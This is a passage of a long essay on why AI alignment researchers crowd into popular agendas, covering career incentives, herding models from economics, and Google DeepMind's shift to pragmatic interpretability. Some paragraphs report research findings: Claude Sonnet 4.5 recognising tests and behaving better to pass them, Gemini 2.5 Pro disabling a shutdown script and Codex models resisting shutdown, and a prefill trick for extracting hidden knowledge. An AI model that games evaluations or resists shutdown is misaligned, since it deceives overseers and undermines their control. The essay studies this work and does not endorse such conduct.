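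Ngo also thinks that fear of publicly criticizing powerful people kept the community from correcting these arguments. He recently discovered that he had once downvoted a forum post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's time there, and he believes this silence led people to take Christiano's good reputation as support for the company's whole strategy. Ngo adds that he did no better himself. He writes that people still hesitate to consider alternatives because they want to stay in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security".

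Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo by describing how restraint had hurt his own group. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them a scratchpad to think in. They decided not to write any of this up and went back to the theory of agents made of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its funding has grown since 2026. Kulveit thinks working on capabilities might have made the group bigger and its members richer and more famous. He says people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

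Another commenter explained this by saying that outsiders usually can't tell a researcher who turned down a job at an AI company from one who could never have got it. Employers in the career-concerns model have the same difficulty, because they see what a manager did but not what the manager knew. Kulveit adds that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it, but would hardly have noticed him if he had been wise enough never to join.

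In a comment on Ngo's essay, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, describes coaching researchers to brush off questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The commenter recalls that changing the practice took months of internal argument, mostly with middle managers, and that things improved as supporting safety work became good for a person's status. This is one person's memory, and it concerns what researchers said in public, so they may still have chosen their projects freely.

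### Replies from the people under criticism

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, described himself as a central example of someone Ngo would like to persuade to change jobs. He wrote that he would have made many of the same decisions as Christiano, and that he ought to change course if those decisions had turned out badly. But he didn't think Ngo had shown this, because Ngo had counted the harm from faster progress and assumed the benefits were close to zero.

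Ngo and Marks also disagree about how good science works. OpenAI's researchers spent years on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, although some of them thought debate and similar methods would matter more in the end. Ngo sees this as a sign that commercial engineering had displaced their original plans. Marks thinks they were right to try the simple method first, because otherwise nobody could tell whether debate added anything over RLHF.

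Marks accused Ngo of undervaluing "legible" progress, by which he meant roughly work that is easy to judge, not what Dai meant by the word. He thought that practical applications show which insights are real, and that people who trust their own sense of deep progress are liable to fall for intellectual fads. By that standard, Bob's small results count in his favor, and a funder who asks for them is making a useful check. Marks conceded that the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of holding back, so people looking back on their careers will tend to overrate action.

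Other readers doubted that bias was the main explanation. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research later has a simple reason to worry less about making them more capable now. Christiano also left OpenAI for a small organization that does theoretical research, which is an odd choice for someone seeking prestige. Ngo answered that a few years at a company may be enough to get most of the benefits, and that he was mainly thinking of people who join a prestigious company and then "tend to do stuff which people there approve of".

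Ngo withdrew one of his claims about motives. He had written that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back an OpenAI paper showing how models improve with scale. Commenters told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had guessed at Amodei's view because Amodei led the team. He also softened his view of the early work on RLHF, at least slightly, after learning that Yudkowsky had praised one of the papers. Ngo is a former insider who misread people he had followed for years, so outsiders have little hope of inferring motives from a table of headcounts.

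### How much of this is herding

Reputational herding requires that people have others to copy and that they care how capable they look. Most of what these critics describe lacks at least one of these conditions.

| What narrows the field | Do researchers act to look able? | Does it need a crowd? |
|---|---|---|
| Funders renew people who have results | No | No |
| Newcomers flinch from a problem they can't start on | No | No |
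| Researchers choose easily judged work before a review | Yes | No |
| Researchers come to believe in whatever work brings rewards | Not knowingly | No, though approving colleagues help |
| Researchers assume that a popular agenda must be good | No | Yes |
| Researchers copy others to avoid failing alone | Yes | Yes |

In Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob, the field narrows purely through selection, because of who gets to stay. Neither of them chose an agenda to impress anyone. Wentworth doesn't add that Alice might avoid an untried problem for fear of failing alone, and his conclusion doesn't require it.

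Self-deception is harder to fit into the economists' account. In their example, Ben knows that the investment is worth making but declines it to protect his reputation. Ngo mostly describes people who have convinced themselves that the rewarded choice is also the right one. If nobody could see their choices, Ben would invest at once, but a researcher who had come to believe in the popular agenda would continue with it, at least for a while.

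Insiders' silence about AI companies looks more like herding, because criticism is riskier for someone who speaks alone, and every insider who keeps quiet makes the next critic stand out more. But these insiders are mainly protecting their standing with powerful people, not their reputation for ability, since nobody would think an engineer less able for criticizing Sam Altman. The insiders are also deciding what to say, which may have little to do with which agenda they choose.

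The closest description of herding is in a comment under Ngo's essay about control, the agenda that Redwood Research made popular. The commenter thinks that Redwood chose control for reasons that depended on its own position, and that many junior researchers then copied the choice without understanding those reasons. Fellowships and small grants pushed them to start building things by about the third day. The commenter thinks they should have spent six weeks reading and two more writing proposals, but that they may have been afraid to tell a mentor or grantmaker they wanted to. The commenter guesses that the mentors would have taken it better than the researchers feared.

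Deferring to Redwood because it seemed to know best would be an information cascade. A junior researcher who doubted that control was the best choice, but joined in because failing at it would look less foolish than failing at something odd, would be herding. One who only hid a wish to read for six weeks would be responding to career concerns, whatever other researchers were doing. The commenter is guessing at these motives and can't say how many people had each.

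Selection can also create the crowd that later researchers copy. Ruth, the newcomer choosing between two offers, might arrive after Alice has left and Bob has stayed, and find many people working on debate and almost nobody on eliciting latent knowledge. She may conclude that experienced researchers consider debate more important, when the difference partly reflects which problem gave quick results. Her future evaluators may make the same mistake and think less of her if she chooses the less popular problem. She then has a reputational reason to join Bob, even though nobody had one when the field began to narrow.

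Selection and strategic conformity should affect new applicants differently. If selection is the only cause, people should apply to the agendas they believe in, and the field should narrow over later rounds of funding. If applicants are conforming strategically, the agendas they choose should differ from the ones they believe in from their first applications, before they have any results. Someone could test this by asking fellowship applicants in confidence which agenda they think is most promising, comparing the answers with the tracks they apply for, and following them through their next few grants. Wentworth, Dai and Ngo have no data of this kind. A gap between belief and choice in the first applications could also have other causes. For instance, applicants might prefer machine-learning projects because the skills would get them a job outside alignment.

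## The view that researchers cluster where progress is possible

Researchers may crowd into an agenda because each of them sees that they can make progress there. If interpretability lets people find out within days that an idea is wrong, many will choose it even when nobody is judging them, and they may be right to. The headcounts that alarm Wentworth would then mostly reflect where alignment researchers have been able to learn something.

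### Fast feedback

One version of this argument comes from a forum discussion of an essay that compared interpretability to the American space program. Space research got money partly because rockets and satellites also had military uses, and the essay suggested that interpretability is growing because it could help AI companies build more capable models. A commenter offered the simpler explanation that interpretability is popular because researchers can make progress on it, with well-defined projects and quick results. The commenter said that most other directions that could help align very advanced AI have neither advantage, and called them "utterly soul grinding to work on".

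The commenter often makes the streetlight criticism themselves, and thought one could reasonably argue that more people should work on the badly defined problems. They only doubted that a hidden commercial motive was needed to explain why so few do.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an example of quick feedback in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The researcher asks the model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the same question about Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part contains the fact. If it doesn't, the researcher has lost little time and tries another part. By contrast, someone with a mistaken definition of agency could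 work on it for years without discovering the mistake.

The same quick results make interpretability work easy to judge, so the career view also predicts that Ruth will choose it. Her choice therefore can't show which view is correct.

### Agendas that win nobody over

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many researchers won't finish the work in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer starts a new research direction, and his attempts to get several research leaders to pursue the same direction failed.

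Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project at OpenAI, replied that interpretability and scalable oversight were counterexamples, since several groups worked on each and both had grown. He also made an argument he called "survival of the fittest". If someone has pursued a direction for many years without persuading anyone else to join, he argued, that may be because the direction isn't very productive, whereas promising directions should gain momentum over time, even if slowly.

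Hilton said he had no strong view on any particular agenda and that other explanations were possible in any given case. He has since taken on an ambitious theoretical project himself. His MATS fellowship profile, *Jacob Hilton*, lists him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theoretical foundations of interpretability.

A lack of recruits is weaker evidence against an agenda if career worries kept people away. Suppose an agenda is equally likely to be productive or unproductive, and that over ten years a productive one has an 80% chance of attracting at least one recruit, compared with 40% for an unproductive one. If nobody joins, the probability that the agenda is productive falls from 50% to 25%. But if career worries cut those chances to 20% and 10%, the same lack of recruits lowers the probability only to 47%. These numbers are invented,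 but they show that the argument weakens as career pressure grows, so it can't be used to show that such pressure is unimportant.

Deference to other researchers also weakens the argument. Hilton formed an independent view, used it to narrow the options to agendas he considered plausible, and was then much more willing to defer when choosing among them. This is sensible for one person with limited time, but if most newcomers do it, an agenda's growth may be partly an information cascade, which makes it weaker evidence that the agenda is productive.

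The argument also depends on enough people having seriously tried the agenda. A respondent to CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of questions for alignment researchers and forum readers, accepted that agent foundations might look too intractable to become useful. But they added that "it looks like barely anyone is trying".

### Problems that researchers can now observe

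Hilton also expected the dangers of AI, if real, to become clearer as AI improved. Theoretical approaches should then become practical ones that researchers can test and revise, and more people should be able to work on them at once. On this account, one would expect a field that is learning to move from theory to experiments.

Evaluation awareness is a good example. Researchers had long predicted that a model might notice a test and behave better because of it, but apart from minor cases nobody saw this before 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published that December. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

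Anthropic's interpretability researchers then used the difference in the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. Subtracting that direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%. Part of this increase could in principle be a side effect if the direction also contained concepts related to misbehavior, though Nanda's team doubts it did. A few years earlier, no model would have shown the behavior strongly enough for anyone to try the experiment.

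The preference for experiments is older than these results. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when the field had perhaps 300 researchers, complained that many of them were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models. It described interpretability as probably the most widely respected direction and argued that progress in deep learning had come from experiments. But it also argued that the techniques in much of the practical work would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

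### Google DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

Nanda's team provides a test of the traction view because it belonged to a popular agenda and publicly abandoned that agenda's most ambitious goal, which was to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In the July interview, Wiblin summarized Nanda's view as being that this vision was "probably dead". Nanda had gone from giving interpretability a low chance of enormous success to giving it a high chance of moderate success.

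By December the team had reorganized its work around problems it thought mattered for making advanced AI safe. Each project now needs a "North Star", such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task" that measures progress toward it on a current model. Researchers start with the simplest method available, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the exploration is productive.

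The main evidence for the change came from sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 studying. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features that a person might be able to name. Researchers judged these autoencoders by how few features they used and how well the model performed with the rebuilt activations. The team found designs that scored better, but it couldn't say what a smaller error meant in practice or how small the error needed to be.

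Google DeepMind learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on specific tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. But on Sonnet 4.5, they did no better than steering with a single pair of prompts.

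Simple methods also worked well when the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. The team ended the project there, without using its more elaborate tools. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

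The traction view predicts roughly what the team did. Its members were disappointed with their progress, so they moved to problems where they expected more, even though they had spent years on the old approach and had to admit their disappointment in public. But the same history counts against a simple version of the view. Research on sparse autoencoders had fast feedback throughout 2024, and the scores kept improving, yet they were a poor guide to whether the team's approach would work. The team learned this only from other tests.

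Reputational concerns could also produce the same change of direction. Proxy tasks make a project easier to judge, which would appeal to a researcher worried about evaluators. A well-known researcher like Nanda can also admit a mistake at less risk than a newcomer. The team denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and points out that people outside the AI companies had recommended a similar approach. It blames some of the earlier choices on taste, saying that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are drawn to sophisticated and intellectually satisfying methods. If so, some of the crowding came from what researchers enjoy and had little to do with their careers or where progress was possible.

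Nanda, one of interpretability's leaders, thinks it is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, so he doesn't treat its popularity as a sign that the field has divided its effort well.

### Following the evidence or the leader

Google DeepMind called on other researchers to join it, and some had already moved. Almost a year earlier, one commenter had published a post about leaving mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internals, for more practical interpretability work. The commenter had sensed that the ambitious work wasn't succeeding but had struggled to make a concrete case. The commenter moved too early to be following the December announcement, but may have heard similar doubts from others. This is a single case, and nothing suggests it was typical.

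Another commenter, who had been skeptical of interpretability for years, thought the failure was foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, one of the agenda's pioneers. Many readers disagreed. If the skeptic is right, many people took up the agenda because a leader did, and they could easily drop it if another leader did.

Nanda supervises projects at MATS, and his fellows may have had little choice. A fellow who joined him in 2026 and took on a practical project might have found the results on sparse autoencoders convincing, trusted him, or accepted whatever project was on offer. Nanda encourages newcomers to learn a mentor's research taste by imitation and to avoid fads, but it may be hard to do both at once.

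Researchers could also have followed leaders in the other direction. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability group, replied with the essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, and the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after the announcement. The timing of researchers' moves could help separate their motives. Those who dropped sparse autoencoders soon after the poor results came out were probably responding to evidence. If many who already knew those results changed only after Nanda's announcement, his example probably mattered more.

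### Traction on the wrong problem

Critics reply that choosing problems for their traction is streetlighting, or working where progress is easy rather than where it is most needed. *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work in AI safety but not on alignment, lists only a handful of groups, including ARC, that work directly on how to align superintelligent AI. A commenter who rates ARC's work highly thought the post badly overstated the shortage, and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, most of it incremental. The disagreement is largely about whether people can learn how to align far more capable models by aligning today's.

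Progress on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones, because the easiest methods can depend on the model being weak. For example, researchers can make a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. Google DeepMind found that this worked better than other methods for getting a model to reveal secret knowledge. A commenter expected it to stop working once models were smart enough to watch for the trick, and suggested testing it on a model that already knows about the trick. A researcher could therefore get excellent feedback for a year on a method that will fail when it is needed.

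In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team tries to avoid working on things just because they are easy. From everything that might help, the team picks the problems it considers essential to making advanced AI go well. It then narrows these to the ones that suit interpretability researchers, and finally to the ones it can study on today's models. The team considers importance first, but these steps would exclude an essential problem that nobody can study yet in any order. The team's usual policy is to wait until better models make such a problem testable, which is reasonable if those models arrive well before the danger does.

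Ngo objected to the whole approach. He thinks major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. He wrote that everyone seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence at a fundamental level, though he later said he should have put this more carefully. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could itself prevent a catastrophe.

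The best defense of working where progress is possible is close to the one Marks gave Ngo, that researchers without feedback rarely discover their own mistakes. Nanda's team misjudged sparse autoencoders for months even though it could run experiments every day. People working on a pure theory of agency have fewer chances to catch such an error. Theory has sometimes succeeded anyway. A commenter on *PSA* gave the example of general relativity, which Einstein built largely from principles, and another replied that it is famous as an exception.

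Still, experiments on weaker systems aren't informative just because theory is difficult. A commenter on the same post argued that a real test of superintelligent alignment requires building the system that might kill everyone, so theory is the better option even if it probably won't work. I find this too strong, because researchers learn something when a method fails on today's models. But success on today's models is much weaker evidence, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns of a related problem. A tool that explains activations in plain language may report that a model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activations represents that thought. The tool could score well on a practical task without giving anyone a true understanding of the model.

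The drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight can be right to start there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the light, where a full search takes one hour, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark, where a full search takes 40 hours. Starting under the light takes 33 hours on average, compared with about 40 if he starts in the dark. His mistake is to stay after he has searched the lit area, and alignment researchers may find it hard to tell when they have reached that point.

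### Asking researchers in private

A confidential survey of fellowship applicants, like the one that could separate selection from conformity, would also help test the traction view against the reputational one. The traction view would gain support if applicants' private judgments matched their public choices. A researcher might think agent foundations is the most important problem but sincerely choose interpretability because they expect to achieve more there. So the survey should ask which agenda applicants would work on in secret, with the same pay and supervision for each. It should ask this before they learn what their peers have chosen, to rule out an information cascade.

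CaML has polled forum readers and a panel of 15 people about controversies in the field, such as whether understanding how language models learn is underrated, but the polls don't compare respondents' answers with the agendas they work on. One reader objected that the questions were so loosely defined that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on what the terms meant.

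## The view that careers reward being different

Career concerns could also lead alignment researchers to choose different agendas. Economists have built several models in which people contradict each other to look able, the same reason Ben copied Anna. The models differ mainly in what evaluators reward and in how much people know about their own talent.

### Contests with one prize

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) compares two ways of rewarding people who predict economic growth. Suppose everyone expects growth of about 2% next year, and one forecaster has private information pointing to 4%. If the shared belief and her private information are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%.

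She may not want to announce her honest forecast of 3%. If the market takes forecasts as honest, it will infer from 3% that her signal was 4%, and it will later judge her talent by how close that signal came to actual growth. Because she expects growth of 3%, she would rather the market thought her signal was 3%. She therefore announces 2.5%, which is closer to what everyone already believed. In equilibrium the market expects forecasters to do this, and they end up giving vaguer forecasts, such as "high" or "low".

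A newspaper contest has the opposite effect. The closest forecaster wins the prize but has to share it if many others are equally close. The honest forecast of 3% is still the most likely to be right, but a forecast slightly further from the shared belief of 2% is almost as likely to be right and has fewer rivals. In a very large contest, each forecaster gives her own signal a weight of (√(t² + 4nt) − t) / 2n, where t is the precision of the signal and n is the precision of the shared belief. The honest weight is t / (t + n). In this example, the contest raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.62, so she forecasts 3.24%.

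A careful observer would look at the size of every forecaster's error and ignore the ranking. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that rankings matter because people have limited attention and find it easier to remember who came first. A hiring manager might likewise remember who started an agenda and forget the fortieth person to join it.

The exaggeration also depends on forecasters starting from a shared belief. Without one, there would be no cluster to avoid, and honesty would be the best strategy even in a contest. Alignment researchers disagree about a lot, so the incentive to exaggerate should be weaker among them than among economic forecasters, unless they agree about which agendas are respectable.

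### Being the only able one

Ben's pay depended on how likely his employers thought he was to be able, not on whether Anna was able too. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) assume instead that an expert is most valuable when he is the only able one. If the premium for being the only able expert is large enough, the second expert always contradicts the first. Otherwise, the second may herd.

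In the earlier example, when able managers share a signal, Ben does better by differing from Anna once a sole able manager is worth about 2.5 times as much as one of two. This assumes that employers see the outcome and take Ben's choice at face value. If he copies Anna, the probability that both managers are able is 0.37, and the probability that only Ben is able is 0.19. If he differs, they can't both be able, but the probability that only he is able rises to 0.33. With independent signals, copying and differing gave Ben the same average reputation, so any premium for being the only able manager would lead him to differ.

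Always contradicting someone is as uninformative as always copying them. If Ben contradicts Anna regardless of what evidence he has seen, an outsider would be wrong to think they each weighed the evidence separately. Two alignment groups with opposite agendas could give the same false impression.

Ruth, the newcomer with two offers, might be worth more to a grantmaker as the only capable person in agent foundations than as one of a hundred in interpretability. But scarcity raises her value only if somebody wants the work. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped its agent foundations research, specialists became scarcer but also lost their best-known employer.

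### Contradicting others to show knowledge

*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) argues that decision makers who worry about their reputations contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. An earlier working paper, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), obtained similar results even without competition for wages or a future job.

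Contradicting the common view can suggest ability because people with good private information rely less on that view. Suppose everyone thinks agenda A has a 70% chance of being a better bet than agenda B. Able researchers get private signals that are right 90% of the time, less able ones get signals that are right 60% of the time, and each researcher knows which type they are. When the signal favors B, an able researcher puts the chance that B is better at 79% and chooses it, while a less able one puts it at 39% and stays with A.

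If everyone follows the evidence like this, only able researchers choose B. An evaluator who initially thought a researcher equally likely to be able or not would be certain that anyone who chose B was able, and would put the probability at only 0.40 for anyone who chose A. This would tempt less able researchers to choose B against their own information, which is anti-herding, but choosing B becomes weaker evidence of ability as more of them do it.

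Ben had no such temptation because he didn't know how able he was. Ottaviani and Sørensen make the same distinction for forecasters. Those who are unsure of their talent stay close to the common view, while those who know their talent well enough exaggerate how much they differ from it. A first-year fellow probably knows less about their own research judgment than someone who has seen several projects succeed or fail.

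Levy also found that some decision makers refuse free advice, perhaps because others might credit the expert for a success. Advisers who care only about the outcome may then distort their recommendations because they expect decision makers to contradict them. A fellow with an unusual proposal might avoid showing it to the researcher best placed to find its flaw, and a mentor who expects to be contradicted might overstate the case for the usual agenda.

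A senior researcher can gain from disagreement even if it makes both sides look worse. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, model two experts with unequal reputations. Suppose the audience thinks the senior expert has a 90% chance of being highly able and the junior a 40% chance. Highly able experts are always right, and others are right 60% of the time. If the audience takes both at their word and never learns the truth, a disagreement lowers the senior expert's reputation from 90% to 83% and the junior's from 40% to 6%. Agreement would raise the junior's to 52%.

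A senior expert who isn't highly able and wants to stay ahead of a junior one may contradict them even when both have seen the same evidence. This incentive disappears if the two start with equal reputations or if the truth is likely enough to come out. In alignment, the truth about which agenda is best may not come out for many years.

An agenda can become popular even in a field full of people who would like to be original. In *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019), a moderate desire to stand out can increase imitation. If fellows dislike copying each other and eight out of ten still choose interpretability, the other two may reasonably infer that the eight had strong evidence. When the desire to differ is strong, people alternate between the options and learn less from each other.

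### Bold beginners and cautious veterans

Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996) considers a manager who makes repeated investment decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. If an early result should move a fast learner halfway to a new opinion and a slow learner only a tenth of the way, a slow learner who wants to pass for a fast one has to overreact. Later the same motive makes the manager too cautious, because a change of course would suggest that the earlier information was poor. This behavior doesn't require a taste for risk or a bonus for spectacular success.

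An alignment researcher who fitted this pattern might announce a new agenda after one striking experiment and still be defending it ten years later. But Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on the goal of completely reverse engineering networks, so the later reluctance to change course is not universal.

Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that uncertainty about one's own talent would reverse the order, because young managers who know little about their ability should be cautious and older ones bolder. Data on the age and boldness of fund managers and forecasters are relevant to this disagreement, though their careers differ from those of alignment researchers.

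### Conformity in the middle

*Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) showed that most managers may turn down an innovation even when it is clearly better than the industry standard. Employers can compare a manager who uses the standard method with many others who had the same luck, and so estimate that manager's ability accurately. They have a much poorer benchmark for an innovator.

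How much this matters to managers depends on how close they are to losing their jobs. Suppose three managers know that their abilities are 30, 50 and 80 out of 100, and their employer dismisses anyone who seems to be below 40. With the standard method, the employer's estimate is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. With the new method, it is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low.

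| Manager's ability | Risk of dismissal with the standard method | Risk of dismissal with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% |

The weakest manager innovates in the hope that the employer will overestimate them. The strongest will keep the job either way, so they might as well use the better method. Only the average manager has something to lose by innovating. In Zwiebel's model, too, managers of very high and very low ability are the most likely to innovate.

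An evaluator may therefore have trouble telling whether an unusual alignment project comes from someone with enough ability to take the risk or from someone whose conventional applications have all failed.

### Credit for getting there first

Some philosophers of science are more hopeful about ambition. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want credit may spread themselves over rival approaches better than scientists who all back the most promising one. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, because society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery.

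Suppose 20 researchers can choose between two agendas. The first succeeds with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2, and the researchers on a successful agenda split one unit of credit equally. If all 20 join the first agenda, each can expect 0.6 / 20, or 0.03 units. A researcher who moved alone to the second agenda could expect 0.2. Others follow until 15 people work on the first agenda and 5 on the second. At that point everyone expects 0.04, and nobody gains by moving.

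In this example, an agenda's chance of success doesn't depend on how many people work on it, as long as someone does. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the split gives a 68% chance that at least one succeeds. If evaluators instead reward researchers only for working on the likelier agenda, all 20 choose it, and the chance of any success falls to 60%. For the split to happen, the credit-seekers only need to expect that evaluators will notice if the second agenda works. They don't need to care about the field or have any private reason to believe in that agenda.

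In alignment, that may take longer than a researcher's career allows, so the field would have to give credit for something else in the meantime.

### New directions and new words

One view is that the field gives credit for novelty itself. A commenter on an alignment forum argued that, without accepted standards of rigor, trends and celebrity have too much influence on which research people admire. The commenter said this rewards researchers for setting new directions, inventing attractive terminology, winning the approval of insiders, and using mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a useful claim.

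Wanting insiders' approval could easily lead a researcher back to work that resembles everyone else's. Someone who followed all of these incentives would probably produce work that looked new but that established researchers were already inclined to like, such as a familiar problem under a new name. The commenter also thought that most people in the field care too much about AI safety to publish something only for their careers if it would draw attention away from more promising work. The comment is an impression of the field and includes no data on which kinds of work raised researchers' status.

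Nate Soares's complaint that talented newcomers each start their own direction fits this account. But newcomers who sincerely disagreed would do the same, and many in agent foundations do sincerely disagree. Another commenter noticed that most forum posts in this style of research explain what is wrong with someone else's framework and very few offer a useful new one, which the commenter blamed on social media rewarding criticism. If that is right, some of the field's visible disagreement exists because disagreeing is easy.

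A researcher can write a contrarian post in a few weeks without anyone's permission, but a contrarian research program needs someone to agree to pay several years of salary. Readers can enjoy an argument they think is probably wrong, while an employer has to decide whether to spend money on it. The same unusual opinion could therefore raise a researcher's standing on a forum and lower their chances of getting a job.

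Some comments under Kidd (2025), *AI safety undervalues founders*, suggest that this happens. One MATS applicant with no technical background had great difficulty finding a mentor who would let a fellow simply think and write about intelligence until a thesis emerged. Most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses. A MATS mentor wrote that fellows' careers gain most from easily judged projects, even when their mentors would prefer them to spend the time thinking. The mentor had started choosing fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

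Researchers are sometimes paid to work on unusual programs, as the few people on the learning-theoretic agenda show. An unusual post can also lead to a paid job. A critic of Kidd's essay was most excited about new organizations whose founders had already shown good strategic judgment, and thought that founders should write publicly to develop and demonstrate it. A contrarian post gives a prospective founder a way to show that judgment. One way to learn how often such posts lead to jobs would be to follow fellows from the same cohort and compare the jobs of those whose unusual posts drew attention with the jobs of the rest.

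### Whether the field undervalues founders

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, thinks AI safety gives researchers more status, higher pay and better access to advisers than people who start organizations, so ambitious people become researchers. This may count against the view that careers reward being different, since one might then expect founders to do especially well. Kidd warns that many of his claims lack substantiation and that, as a founder himself, he has a conflict of interest.

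Kidd's main concern is growth. Applications from would-be MATS mentors were rising 2.2-fold a year and those from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers placed in the field was rising only 1.25-fold. He wants more founders to create places for these applicants. He attributes founders' low status partly to the academic background of the movements that popularized AI safety and partly to podcast hosts who prefer to interview researchers. He adds that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. Many of the founders with high status, such as Beth Barnes of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, work in research-heavy roles.

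A MATS mentor replied that founding an organization is already quite prestigious, at least if it seems to have momentum. The mentor thought it unwise to encourage junior people to try, because founders have no one to defer to and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The mentor also thought most attempts to start interpretability organizations looked doomed. Kidd answered that it is normal for many small ventures to fail in a healthy startup ecosystem. Another commenter asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps DeepMind, who have high status.

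Kidd and his critics may be describing different moments in a founder's career. Momentum brings prestige to people whose organizations have begun to succeed, but a newcomer has to decide whether to start one before knowing if it will. If one founder in ten ends up with five times the standing of a salaried researcher, and the other nine with a fifth of it, the average founder has about two-thirds of a salaried researcher's standing. People overlook this because they hear only about the founders who became famous. The same bias affects judgments about new agendas, because researchers remember that control made Redwood well known and forget the proposals that nobody took up.

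Starting an organization also doesn't require a new idea about alignment. Kidd thinks existing agendas, including control, interpretability and scalable oversight, can absorb many more people, so the founders he wants might make the popular agendas larger. One critic feared this, and wrote that people recruited by others tend to move from the real problem to an easier one. Low status for founders would therefore be weak evidence against the view that careers reward new agendas.

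### When each incentive should prevail

A researcher's rank affects the incentive to be different mostly by determining how far they are from the next cutoff. Ruth faced long odds when she applied to fellowships. If she thought a conventional proposal would fall just short, an unusual one was worth trying because reactions to it would vary more. Once she was a fellow, she would probably get an extension, as would most of her cohort, and a strange project would put that at risk. If researchers respond this way, they should propose more unusual projects in their applications than they pursue afterward. Established researchers would again be free to take risks, though a few might contradict their juniors just to stay ahead of them.

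Ruth's choice of project should also depend on how good her work must be to get her a post. Suppose a conventional project has a 5% chance of being the best in her cohort and a 90% chance of producing something publishable, while an unusual one has an 8% chance of being the best and a 40% chance of producing something publishable. She should choose the unusual project if only the best one leads to a post, and the conventional project if any publishable work is enough. A company hiring several similar engineers for an existing team is closer to accepting any publishable work. A grantmaker who follows what Kidd calls a "hits-based approach", accepting many failures for a few large successes, is closer to rewarding only the best project.

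The incentives to conform and to differ both depend on what evaluators believe about able researchers. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. An evaluator who thinks the best researchers see what others miss will reward dissent, and may also reward people who only pretend to disagree.

Credit for priority works only if evaluators can recognize a good unusual idea. In the example with 20 researchers, suppose evaluators would notice a success in the second agenda only a quarter of the time, because few of them understand the work. The expected credit for that agenda falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the split between the agendas changes from 15 and 5 to 19 and 1, even though the second agenda is as promising as before. Better tests could bring some of those researchers back. Kidd thinks demand may surge for Connectors,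 the MATS name for people who create new agendas, once AI agents make theoretical ideas easier to test.

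## Whether career risk makes professionals conform: evidence from finance and forecasting

Finance is a good place to look for reputational herding because public data often show what each professional chose, how it turned out and whether that person kept the job. If career risk causes conformity, employers must penalize unusual choices more than the results alone would explain, and the people most exposed to that penalty must make fewer unusual choices.

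### Young fund managers

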